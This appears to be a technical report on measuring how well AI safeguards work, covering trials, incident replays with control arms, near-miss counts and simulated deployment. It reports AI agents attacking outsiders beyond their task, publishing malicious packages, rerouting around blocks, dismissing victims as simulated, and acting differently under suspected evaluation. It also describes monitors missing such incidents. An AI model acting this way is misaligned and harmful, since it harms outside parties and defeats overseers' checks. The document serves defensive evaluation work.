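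Over 30 days, the filtered group's average views of offensive comments fell from 2.29 to 2.07, while the control group's rose from 2.25 to 2.35. Relative to the control group's change, the filtered group's views fell by 14% (a ratio of ratios of 0.86). Grüning and Katsaros report 12%, which comes from comparing the two groups after the change. The figures are close because random assignment had made the groups similar at the start. The effect was small because many people saw a comment before anyone reported it.

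The second trial, which began in November 2023, scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared. Views of offensive posts were 95% lower than in the control group, and views of offensive comments were about 70% lower.

Neither trial found a significant change in how much offensive content people created. Grüning and Katsaros suggest that hiding content does not change behaviour when the people who wrote it don't know it has been hidden. That conclusion is less secure than it would normally be with this many users, because so few of them wrote anything offensive. In the first trial, the filtered group created about 650 offensive comments afterwards and the control group about 600. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval from roughly a quarter fewer to two-fifths more in the filtered group than in the control group. The smallest effect the trials could reliably detect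 was 0.02 standard deviations, which is equivalent to more than half the average number of offensive comments per user.

The way users entered the first trial would suit trials of AI safeguards well. An operator could randomise a run only when a monitor flags an action. This leaves out runs in which the safeguard would never have acted, whose incidents would add noise to the comparison.

### Staging the safeguard or switching it on and off

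If every system will eventually get the safeguard, the operator can instead randomise the order in which groups of systems get it. With five groups over six months, none has it in the first month, and one more group gets it each month until all five have it in the sixth. The operator compares groups that have the safeguard with groups still waiting in the same month, so a new model that arrives in the third month affects both.

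A staged rollout takes nearly twice as many runs as an even split, because the first and last months provide no comparison and some other months compare groups of very unequal size. If some groups are always riskier than others, adjusting for those differences raises the number of runs to about three times that of an even split. Staging sacrifices little protection when engineers can only install the safeguard gradually. If they could install it everywhere today, each month of waiting exposes some systems to avoidable harm, which is hard to defend if an incident would be grave.

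The order in which systems get the safeguard has to be random. An operator that starts with its most worrying systems brings back regression to the mean, and one that starts with volunteers may be giving the safeguard to its most careful teams first. *Safe Velocity* (2019), which uses Microsoft's Office applications as its example, distinguishes an ordinary phased rollout from a controlled one, which is the only one of the two that can measure the effect of a single feature.

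A safeguard on shared equipment, such as a firewall for a whole cluster, may be impossible to apply to only some runs. The operator can instead switch it on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compare the cluster with itself. This avoids the problem of permanent differences between systems, but effects can carry over from one week to the next. An agent might steal a password in an unprotected week and use it in a protected one, and the resulting incident would count against the safeguard. Engineers can limit this by rebuilding the environment at each switch and discarding data from the first day or so. The design also requires turning off protection that is already in place, so it suits the study of mild harms and of side effects, such as how much legitimate work the firewall blocks.

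### Recording without blocking

In log-only mode, a safeguard examines every run and records what it would have blocked, but lets everything through. The log shows how often the safeguard would act, and people can review the entries to see how many are false alarms. Estimating the flag rate takes far fewer runs than estimating the incident rate, because flags are more common. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test like this, on real traffic, of a new filter against harmful use. The filter flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with a reported 0.38% for an earlier system. At 0.05%, 200,000 exchanges would produce about 100 flags, enough to estimate the flag rate to within about 20%. A lower flag rate means fewer interruptions, but it does not show whether the filter misses more harmful use.

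A log also doesn't show what an agent would do after a block. Anthropic checked its incident transcripts with auto mode, a safeguard in its coding product that reviews actions before they run. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic then replayed some runs from the point of a block, and the two models with similar denial rates responded quite differently. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions by another route and met further blocks, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. The internal model rarely continued its attack after a block, but blocks were so infrequent that they might not have prevented the harm.

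Log-only mode also withholds protection. If the new monitor is the only safeguard that could stop a break-in, recording the break-in and letting it continue is indefensible. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping its existing safeguards on, limiting the trial to a few days, and stopping a run immediately if the monitor raises a flag of the highest severity.

### When several safeguards arrive together

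The laboratories added several controls at once after the 2026 incidents, so even an ideal comparison group would show only the combined effect of those controls.

If a safeguard has several parts, randomly assigning different parts to different groups can help separate their effects. An undated internal Facebook plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed this for three changes intended to reduce inflammatory content in countries at risk of violence. One slowed posts that were spreading quickly through resharing, another reduced the reach of reshares of reshares, and the third stopped the ranking system from favouring posts it predicted people would reshare. For one month, three test groups would together contain 3% of users, and a control group would contain 1%. The experiment was meant to find the best change or combination, but three test groups are too few to test each change alone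 and the combinations as well.

Serious AI incidents are too rare to divide among several groups. An operator can instead use a test environment where failures are common and switch off the safeguard's components one at a time. With 100 runs per setting, the operator can usually distinguish a 50% failure rate from a 30% one. This shows how much each component adds when the others are working, which may be very different from what it would do alone.

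Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each stop 90% of escape attempts. The table shows how many of 1,000 attempts succeed if the two fail independently, and if they fail on the same attempts.

| Safeguards switched on | Independent failures | Same failures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sandbox only | 100 | 100 |
| Monitor only | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 100 |

In the last column, switching off either safeguard alone changes nothing, so each looks useless. An operator that removed both on that evidence would see ten times as many escapes. Operators can avoid this mistake by testing each component alone and testing with all of them off. With four components, switching each off in turn takes five settings, including the full package, while testing every combination takes 16.

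After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often models compromised systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could drop below 1% of the baseline when the models ran with the system prompt and harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A system prompt contains a model's standing instructions, and a harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. Because OpenAI changed both, the result does not show which one mattered. Testing the Codex prompt with the original harness, and the original prompt with the Codex harness, would help separate their effects.

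Some components cannot be switched off for a comparison. Engineers can compare a newly trained model with an earlier version, but the two may differ in many ways besides their safety training. OpenAI's plan also includes a more centralised response to incidents, which depends on staff and needs a drill rather than a test of the model. Results from a test environment may also be a poor guide to real work if agents try different routes there.

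### When the harm moves elsewhere

A safeguard can reduce incidents on the route it protects by shifting them to another. Suppose a company adds a filter to its package service, and incidents through that service fall from 20 to 5 while incidents through all other routes rise from 10 to 19. Incidents through the package service have fallen by 75%, but the total has fallen by only 20%, from 30 to 24. The evaluator should count incidents on every route an agent could plausibly use, and check the rise on other routes against a comparison group before attributing it to the filter.

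Road engineers call this accident migration. Drivers may avoid a speed camera by taking another road, or brake sharply before it and accelerate afterwards. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005), in *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures?*, cite a study of 49 cameras in Cambridgeshire that looked for the second effect. It counted accidents in circles of different sizes around the cameras. Injury accidents fell by 46% within 250 metres of a camera and by 21% within two kilometres. If the accidents had only moved up the road, the wider circle would have shown little or no fall. But the wider circle would still miss accidents on more distant roads.

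Detecting diverted traffic requires traffic counts, such as those used in the earlier estimate for 62 fixed cameras. Mountain and colleagues note that accident counts alone cannot separate the effect of lower speeds from that of diverted traffic, even in a randomised trial. An AI operator likewise needs to record where agents and their users go after a block, as well as count incidents.

Users can also offset part of a safeguard's effect without switching to a new route. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on the platform TipTop in which some users got randomly chosen posts instead of the usual recommendations. They viewed 27% fewer toxic posts in a month but were 18% more likely to share a toxic post after seeing it. Multiplying the two averages suggests that toxic sharing fell by only about 14%. This figure is rough because the intervention changed which posts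 people saw and which users stayed on the platform.

In a randomised trial, displacement can make a safeguard look much better than it is. Suppose two halves of a service would each have 50 incidents without a safeguard. The safeguard removes 40 from the protected half, but 30 of those move to the unprotected half. The protected half then has 10 incidents and the unprotected half has 80, so the safeguard appears to cut incidents by 88%, although the total has fallen by only 10%. To detect this, the operator can randomly assign some clusters to have 20% of their runs protected and others to have 80%. If unprotected runs have incidents more often in the 80% clusters, some of the harm is probably moving to them.

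## Replaying the incident with and without the safeguard

Randomised trials of live systems need a lot of exposure, and when the potential harm is grave, nobody can justify running half the trial without the safeguard. AI developers can often avoid both problems by replaying the incident with and without the safeguard. This is possible because an AI agent's situation, unlike that of a driver on a wet road, consists mostly of text: its instructions, its work so far and whatever its tools have returned. A developer that has kept this text and the model can restore the moment before the failure in a sealed copy and run the model from there as many times as needed.

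### The procedure

1. Restore the context. Load the same model, instructions and transcript up to the chosen moment, and rebuild the files, accounts and services the agent could reach. Simulate anything that belongs to an outsider.
2. Run two arms many times each, one with the safeguard and a control arm without it, and keep everything else the same.
3. Score the runs blind. The person or model that judges them should not know which arm a run came from, which means removing the safeguard's own messages from the transcript first.
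4. Calculate the index of effectiveness for that situation from the two failure rates.
5. Vary the scenario, with different starting points, targets, tasks and models, and repeat.

The first step, rebuilding the incident, takes more judgment than it seems to. In the exercise that AISI stopped in July, one agent left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. An engineer who rebuilds the exercise without those accounts and files, and with a corrected prompt, may remove two causes of the failure and then credit the safeguard when the failure doesn't recur.

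### Why the control arm matters

Regression to the mean can also make a useless safeguard look effective in a replay. Suppose a situation goes wrong in 10% of runs, and a laboratory picks it for replay because it went wrong once. If the laboratory adds a useless safeguard, each replay still has a 90% chance of going well. Ten replays in a row will all go well 35% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring the chance of a perfect score below 5%. To calculate that number, the laboratory has to know the 10% failure rate, which it can learn only by running the situation without the safeguard.

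AISI's exercise was similar to this example. Agents went wrong in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, so one more run with nothing changed would have had about a 92% chance of no problem. This figure is rough because the runs covered seven models and two simulated networks, and because the leftovers meant the runs were not independent.

Replaying many incidents once each does not solve the problem. Suppose 100 situations go wrong half the time and another 900 go wrong 2% of the time. In one round about 68 fail, 50 from the first group and 18 from the second. If the laboratory replays those 68 with a useless safeguard, only about 25 fail again, and the safeguard appears to have prevented 63% of the failures. A control arm that replays the same 68 without the safeguard would also produce about 25 failures, so the comparison would show no benefit.

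With a control arm, the number of replays needed is manageable. The table shows roughly how many each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Failure rate without the safeguard | Failure rate with it | Replays per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 10% | 1% | 97 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

With live incidents, even a 50% chance of confirming that a safeguard halved the incident rate requires over a million runs before the change and as many after. Replays need far fewer runs because each one starts from a situation in which failure is fairly likely. But 430 replays of one transcript are evidence about only one situation. Anthropic similarly notes that further samples from the same few actions in its own replays add little precision because they resemble one another so closely.

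### OpenAI's replay of July 2026

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions, this time with the new safeguards on. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI notes in a footnote that a replay may not reproduce the misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

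The footnote describes the problem that a control arm solves, but OpenAI gives no catch rates and mentions no replays with the safeguards off. How much the lack of such replays matters depends on the safeguard. An evaluator can judge a monitor by the share of attempted misaligned actions that it catches, so replays in which the model behaves well don't count. But OpenAI had also trained the model further to make such attempts rarer. Without replays of the old model, an evaluator can't tell whether a drop in attempts is due to training or luck.

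One of the misses is a good reason to fix the scoring rules in advance. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI lists this among its low-severity cases. A scorer who rates consequences would agree, but one who rates what the model attempted might not. If a laboratory changed standards between the runs with and without the safeguard, it could find a benefit that doesn't exist.

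### A written rule, tested with both arms

A later AISI test did include the comparison. It simulated a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet connection appeared to be on by accident. Other models simulated the tools, so the agent, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could not reach any real system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took malicious action against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

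The rate fell from 12% to 0.4%. The index is 0.03, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 86% to 99%. About a thousand simulated runs were enough to show that a few words of instruction had a large effect, without putting any outsider at risk. The rule would also have been new in the original incidents. AISI had not told its agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were in scope.

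Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the transcript of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, and in none without a reminder. The real run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a sentence at the top of the instructions may protect a short run much better than a long one, and an evaluator should replay both.

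Adding more arms to the replay can show which information changes the model's behavior. In replays of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, the model acted against the company's site 69% of the time. With an added record showing that the business was long established, the rate was 67%, since the model already knew that the company was real. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note in the user's turn cut it to zero. For this model, a safeguard that states who has given permission is more promising than one that points out what is real.

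### A stop that may have been luck

A replay can also change how we interpret good behaviour. Of the three models in the incidents that Anthropic first disclosed, only the internal research model stopped after recognising a real company, which suggested better judgment. Anthropic restarted that model from the point where it stopped and let it take up to ten further actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been luck.

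Anthropic notes that a low chance of stopping at one moment is not enough to predict how a run ends. If the 5.5% chance applied independently to every ten actions, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if the same cause kept it going from one stretch to the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

In the same replays, the model always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never stopped when the statement said the internet was simulated. With a neutral statement, it stopped 14% of the time, more than twice as often as with no statement. That difference may be chance, or any interruption may make a model reconsider. A safeguard that works by interrupting an agent should therefore be compared with a control arm in which something irrelevant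 interrupts the agent.

Anthropic also tested an approved way to give up, a possible safeguard that none of the incident runs had in working order. It told the internal model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid justification. When replayed from the point where its target had disappeared, the model took that option within four turns in every run. When replayed from a later point, where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in only 40% of runs. An evaluator's judgment of the safeguard would therefore have depended heavily on which starting point they chose. The option also has to work. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a misconfiguration prevented it.

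### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Running a monitor over a stored transcript takes less work than a full replay, but it shows only whether the monitor would have raised an alarm on those particular actions. Anthropic reports that the live blocking monitors it built after the incidents reliably catch this kind of behaviour, though it gives no figures. Monitors designed with the incidents in mind ought to do well on those incidents. Anthropic also tested three other safeguards. It had not built the first two for this kind of failure, but the third is meant to catch unusually reckless actions as well as sabotage.

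| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against misuse for hacking | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode, which reviews actions before they run | Blocked most actions | Blocked most actions | Missed most actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |

The classifiers' perfect score means little here. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would also trigger on legitimate exercises, so Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests. A replay study therefore needs harmless runs as well as incidents, because otherwise a safeguard that blocks everything will get the best score.

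The offline monitor's mixed record is more worrying. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation misled it. It flagged the internal model's incident, but Anthropic thinks it probably would not have done so if that model had not noticed and described the harm. Another run of the same model might have caused the same damage without mentioning it. One transcript is also only one sample of a monitor's performance, so an evaluator can get a better estimate by generating many versions of the failure and running the monitor on all of them.

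### Comparing old and new models in a rebuilt incident

A model restarted from a transcript inherits a history of bad decisions and may simply continue them, so Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that models start from the beginning. Models could solve it only by going outside the permitted scope, onto a realistic but fake internet. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious software, in 82% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Opus 5, which is also newer than Mythos 5, did so in 31%.

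The gap is far too large to be chance, but it exaggerates how much models have improved. Five other models, four of them from the earlier Claude 4 series, ranged from 12% to 39%. The average for all seven models other than Mythos 5 was 26%, so the two newest are slightly worse than average. Mythos 5 drew attention because it was unusually bad, so almost any successor would have looked like an improvement.

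A fairer test of a change in training starts two models from the same point. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with extra tasks, such as ones that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It scored the models for biased reasoning, meaning explaining away inconvenient evidence, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The shared starting point averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8. This is better evidence for the training than the comparison with Mythos 5.1, which differs from its predecessor in many other ways. It may still not isolate the effect of the extra tasks, because Anthropic had also changed the released version's rewards to discourage unnecessary questions.

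### Safeguards fitted to the last incident

Replaying a failure is not an independent test of a safeguard that a laboratory designed around that failure. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that automates the design step. After an incident, an agent summarises what went wrong and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. The paper reports a success rate above 95% at preventing recurrence. In one example, a sensitive file is copied into an unprotected folder, and the resulting rule blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. Replaying the original incident would not reveal two faults in this rule. Read literally, it would allow a sensitive file to be copied if the file started out in a user's folder, and it would block harmless copies from system directories.

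Models can also seem fitted to a particular incident. Anthropic placed Opus 5 at the decisive moment in three of the incident transcripts. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost never in the internal model's transcript. An evaluator with only the Mythos 5 transcript would have concluded that the problem was solved.

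Tests from different laboratories can also rank models in opposite orders. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no legitimate reason to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says that it did not build training tasks to imitate this test or the incident, although its training penalises cheating in general. It also warns that Astra's result covers only two planted services in one kind of exercise. That limitation matters, because AISI reported later that month that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than previous OpenAI models.

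To test whether the safeguard works beyond the original incident, one team can design it from that incident while another writes variants with a different route, target and type of task, which the first team does not see. If the safeguard cuts failures by 90% in replays of the original and by 20% in the variants, 20% is the better forecast of its effect on the next incident.

A replica can also be too mild to test a safeguard. None of the eight production models that Anthropic put through a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack carried it out, so no safeguard could have reduced the rate. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, which shows that the replica can reveal the behaviour when it is present. A model like this can also supply failures for testing a monitor, though the monitor might not do as well against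 an ordinary model.

### When the model knows it is a simulation

In every harmful run of Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in its reasoning. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the rest it accepted the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. That belief was wrong in the real incident but right in the exercise, which makes the behaviour in the exercise harder to condemn and the 82% harder to interpret.

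The error could go in either direction, because a model may be reckless if it thinks nothing is at stake or careful if it thinks someone is grading it. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

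A control arm helps because both arms contain the same clues that the replay is a test. If suspicion doubles the failure rate in each, the ratio between them stays the same. Anthropic also places more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, partly because the AI graders that score its replays may be miscalibrated. The ratio is misleading when the safeguard makes the replay look more like a test. A prominent notice about forbidden systems, for example, might have this effect, and the model might behave better for that reason alone.

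Evaluators can measure how convincing a reconstruction is by showing a judge the original continuation and the replay and asking which is real. OpenAI did this for its simulations of ordinary coding work, using a model as the judge. The judge picked the replay as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The agent may still detect a replay that fools the judge, because it can probe its surroundings and the judge can only read.

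Even a perfect reconstruction measures only part of the risk. The number of incidents to expect is

exposure × probability that the situation arises × probability of failure once it does

and a replay estimates the last term. Anthropic says that it does not know how often the conditions in its exercise, such as an impossible task with unclear permission, occur in real use. Its automated tester also tries actively to draw out bad behaviour, so the failure rates are probably higher than in a fixed environment.

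### Judging preventability from written accounts

For many incidents, the developer no longer has the model or the logs, or will not share them, so outsiders have only the published account. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 52 such accounts, from 2016 to early 2026, in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They judged that layered controls around the model, such as permission gates, sandboxes, filters and monitors, could have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and partly prevented 11, and that the remaining one was mainly a problem with the model's own goals.

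The 77% is reasonable evidence that many incidents passed through a point where a control could have acted, but it does not estimate how well such controls work. Ng and colleagues argue for these controls, and they coded incidents by what a *functional* layer would have done, which assumes the layer does not fail. They treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for each case.

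Hindsight bias inflates judgments like these, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In one incident in the survey, an agent deleted a company's database during a freeze on code changes. Requiring approval for deletions might not have prevented this, even though it seems obvious to a reader that it would have. The request might have been one of dozens that day, and a busy engineer might have clicked yes. The written account leaves out the other requests, and it cannot show whether the agent would have done something else if refused.

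The Mythos 5 incident shows that a judgment on paper can be far from what a test would find. The model decided to publish a malicious package more than 1,300 actions before it did so. Anthropic's offline monitor missed it, though almost anyone coding the incident from a written account would say that a monitor reading the transcript should have caught it.

If only written accounts of the incidents are available, an evaluator can reduce hindsight bias by cutting each account off just before the failure and mixing it with accounts of similar work that ended well. Reviewers who don't know the endings then mark the actions they would have blocked. How often they would have stopped the incidents is informative only when compared with how often they would have stopped the harmless work.

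## Learning from near misses and simulated use

Replaying an incident does not show how often the situation that led to it arises. An evaluator with too few incidents to measure a safeguard's effect in ordinary use can instead count the more frequent events that can lead to an incident, or simulate ordinary use with and without the safeguard and estimate both failure rates directly.

### Counting events on the way to harm

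A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or stopped by itself. If agents probe their sandbox once in 500 runs, evaluators would need about 12,000 runs before the safeguard was added and another 12,000 after it to have a 50% chance of detecting that the rate of probing had halved. For incidents at Anthropic's rate, they would need over a million runs in each period.

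This helps only if probes and incidents fall together. The expected number of incidents is the number of near misses multiplied by the share that turn into incidents, so the index of effectiveness for incidents is

(near misses after / near misses before) × (share becoming incidents after / share before)

at equal exposure. A near-miss count supplies only the first ratio. It can stand in for incidents if the safeguard changes harm through the near misses and in no other way, and if the evaluator knows how much harm changes when they do. In the simplest case the share stays the same, and incidents fall by the same percentage as near misses.

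Speed cameras offer a rare chance to check a proxy measure, in this case vehicle speed, against the harm itself. Allsop had speed surveys from before and after cameras were installed at nearly 2,000 British sites. Speed is a good proxy because a survey can time many vehicles, so chance affects it much less than it affects a handful of collisions. Research on many kinds of road had also found that injury collisions vary with roughly the square of average speed. At fixed urban sites, average speed fell by about 16%, so injury collisions should have fallen to 0.84², or about 71%, of their former number.

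| Type of site | Fall in average speed | Fall in injury collisions predicted from speed | Fall recorded, allowing for trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed urban | 16% | 29% | 22.4% |
| Fixed rural | 8% | 15% | 33.2% |
| Mobile urban | 3.5% | 7% | 22.4% |
| Mobile rural | 2% | 4% | 15.5% |

At fixed rural sites, collisions fell by more than twice as much as the square rule predicted from the change in speeds. Regression to the mean explains some of the gap, but Allsop's rough correction for it, based on collisions in earlier years, only lowers the recorded fall to 27.4%. The square rule also probably underestimated the effect of slower traffic at these sites. It came from ordinary roads, but officials had chosen sites with a history of speed-related collisions, where slowing the traffic should prevent more harm. Chance may have contributed too, since only about 50 fixed rural sites had speed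 surveys.

At fixed urban sites, collisions fell by less than predicted, and correcting for regression to the mean widens the gap by lowering the recorded fall to 15.7%. Some drivers brake suddenly at a camera and then accelerate away, which may be one reason for the gap. If the surveys timed vehicles close to the camera, they would overstate the slowdown on the rest of the site, which could be 1.5 km long. Sudden braking also causes some collisions, and a drop in average speed would not reveal that harm.

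After weighing all the evidence, Allsop judged that injury collisions fell by 20–25% at urban sites with fixed cameras and by 20–30% at rural ones. Someone with only the speed surveys would have concluded that the cameras worked about twice as well in towns as in the country.

### When near misses fall and harm does not

Near misses in an AI sandbox might be blocked network requests, scans of addresses outside the task, or attempts to read passwords the task does not require. Suppose agents probe their sandboxes 1,000 times a quarter. Of these, 980 probes are casual and never cause an incident. The other 20 are determined, and each has a 10% chance of causing one.

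| Safeguard | Probes per quarter | Incidents expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2 |
| A warning that prevents 90% of casual probes | 118 | 2 |
| A seal that defeats 90% of the probes that would have succeeded | 1,000 | 0.2 |

The warning prevents no incidents even though it cuts near misses by 88%, while the seal prevents 90% of incidents without changing the near-miss count. A good seal might raise that count, because a blocked agent may try another route, as Claude Mythos 5 often did in Anthropic's replays.

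The evaluator should therefore measure events that happen after the safeguard acts but before any harm. For the seal, the evaluator would count agents that reach the internet instead of agents that try. The warning acts earlier, on the decision to probe, so the evaluator needs to separate casual probes from determined ones, and can do this by grading near misses by how far each one got. If a safeguard cuts connection tests by 90%, attempts to exploit a flaw by 60% and successful exits from the sandbox by 30%, it is mostly removing harmless events, and 30% is the best available guide to its effect on incidents.

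### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate failure rates without waiting for failures in real use. OpenAI developed the method to forecast how a new model would behave.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
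2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

To judge a safeguard, an evaluator would run steps 1 to 4 twice, once with the safeguard and once without.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in its GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 responses would typically be estimated as 15 or about 7.

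Some errors were much larger. The worst one for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and a real rate of 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. On average, the simulation was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes an evaluator most needs to detect.

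To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation. Any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment, since the model and the kind of conversation were the same. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had generated the simulated responses with different software than it used to serve real users, and it has since fixed that.

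The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated responses. The simulation also produces only one response per conversation. OpenAI found no clear benefit from simulating more, but an incident like Mythos 5's, which involved more than 1,800 actions, would not fit into a single chat reply.

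### Running both arms on the same conversations

A typical error of 1.5 would hide the effect of many useful safeguards if the evaluator compared a simulated rate with a real one. Simulating the same conversations with and without the safeguard removes much of that error, because whatever makes the sample unusual affects both rates.

Suppose a model gives 50 harmful responses to 100,000 messages, and a filter blocks 10 of them. If the evaluator tests the two arms on separate samples, the counts of 50 and 40 have standard errors of about 7.1 and 6.3, and their difference of 10 has a standard error of 9.5. The filter could easily be useless. If the filter instead reads the very responses that the unfiltered model produced, the two counts rise and fall together. The variance of the difference is

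variance of the first count + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance

or 50 + 40 − 2 × 40 = 10, which gives a standard error of 3.2. The evaluator now knows the difference more precisely than either count, and has good evidence that the filter works. Separate samples would need nine times as many messages to match this.

A change in training requires a little more work, because the retrained model produces its own responses. The evaluator can give both models the same messages and generate many responses to each. If retraining cuts the chance of failure by a fifth on every message, random variation in which messages are sampled adds only a fifth as much noise to the difference between the two failure rates as it does to the original rate. The remaining noise comes from randomness in the responses, and generating more responses reduces it.

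Using the same conversations also guards against changes in how people use a system. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category's rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of that.

Faults in the simulation can also cancel out when two models are compared. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, harassing responses in real use fell by 20%, from 70.4 to 56.0 per 100,000. The simulated rates were only about half as high, but they fell by a similar proportion, 15%, from 34.2 to 29.2. The faults don't cancel reliably, though. Over the same change of model, sexual content that broke OpenAI's rules rose by 67% in real use but fell by 33% in the simulation.

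Williams and colleagues tested whether simulations correctly predicted a rise or fall in each of nine kinds of forbidden content across three changes of model. The simulations got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only eight of the other 14, which is close to chance. If safeguards behave like changes of model, comparing simulations with and without a safeguard should usually show a reduction when the safeguard cuts failures by a third or more, but will often get the direction wrong when its effect is smaller.

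### Forecasting from the worst cases

When failures are too rare to appear in a simulation, an evaluator can measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate. A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still have a small chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance for each request in a test set, often by directly calculating the model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer. The requests with the highest estimated chances matter most.

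As the number of requests grows, the highest chance of success among them, *p*, tends to rise in a regular way. Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln *p* by roughly the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 3.9, so the most dangerous of 100,000 requests should succeed about 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest chances in the test set instead of relying on two points.

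They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a model is anywhere near a dangerous threshold, but it would reveal a safeguard's effect only if the effect were very large. The ten highest values also depend heavily on which requests are in the test set, so an evaluator comparing two arms should use the same requests in both.

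### Making failures common and weighting them back

Importance sampling also deals with rare failures, but it produces them deliberately. Engineers alter a copy of the model so that it fails often. To correct for this, they weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output.

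Suppose a coding model makes a dangerous mistake in 10 of every million outputs. The mistake takes two forms, and an altered copy of the model produces both far more often.

| Form of failure | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Weight | Expected in 1,000 altered outputs | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 in a million | 8% | 0.0001 | 80 | 0.008 |
| B | 2 in a million | 1% | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.002 |

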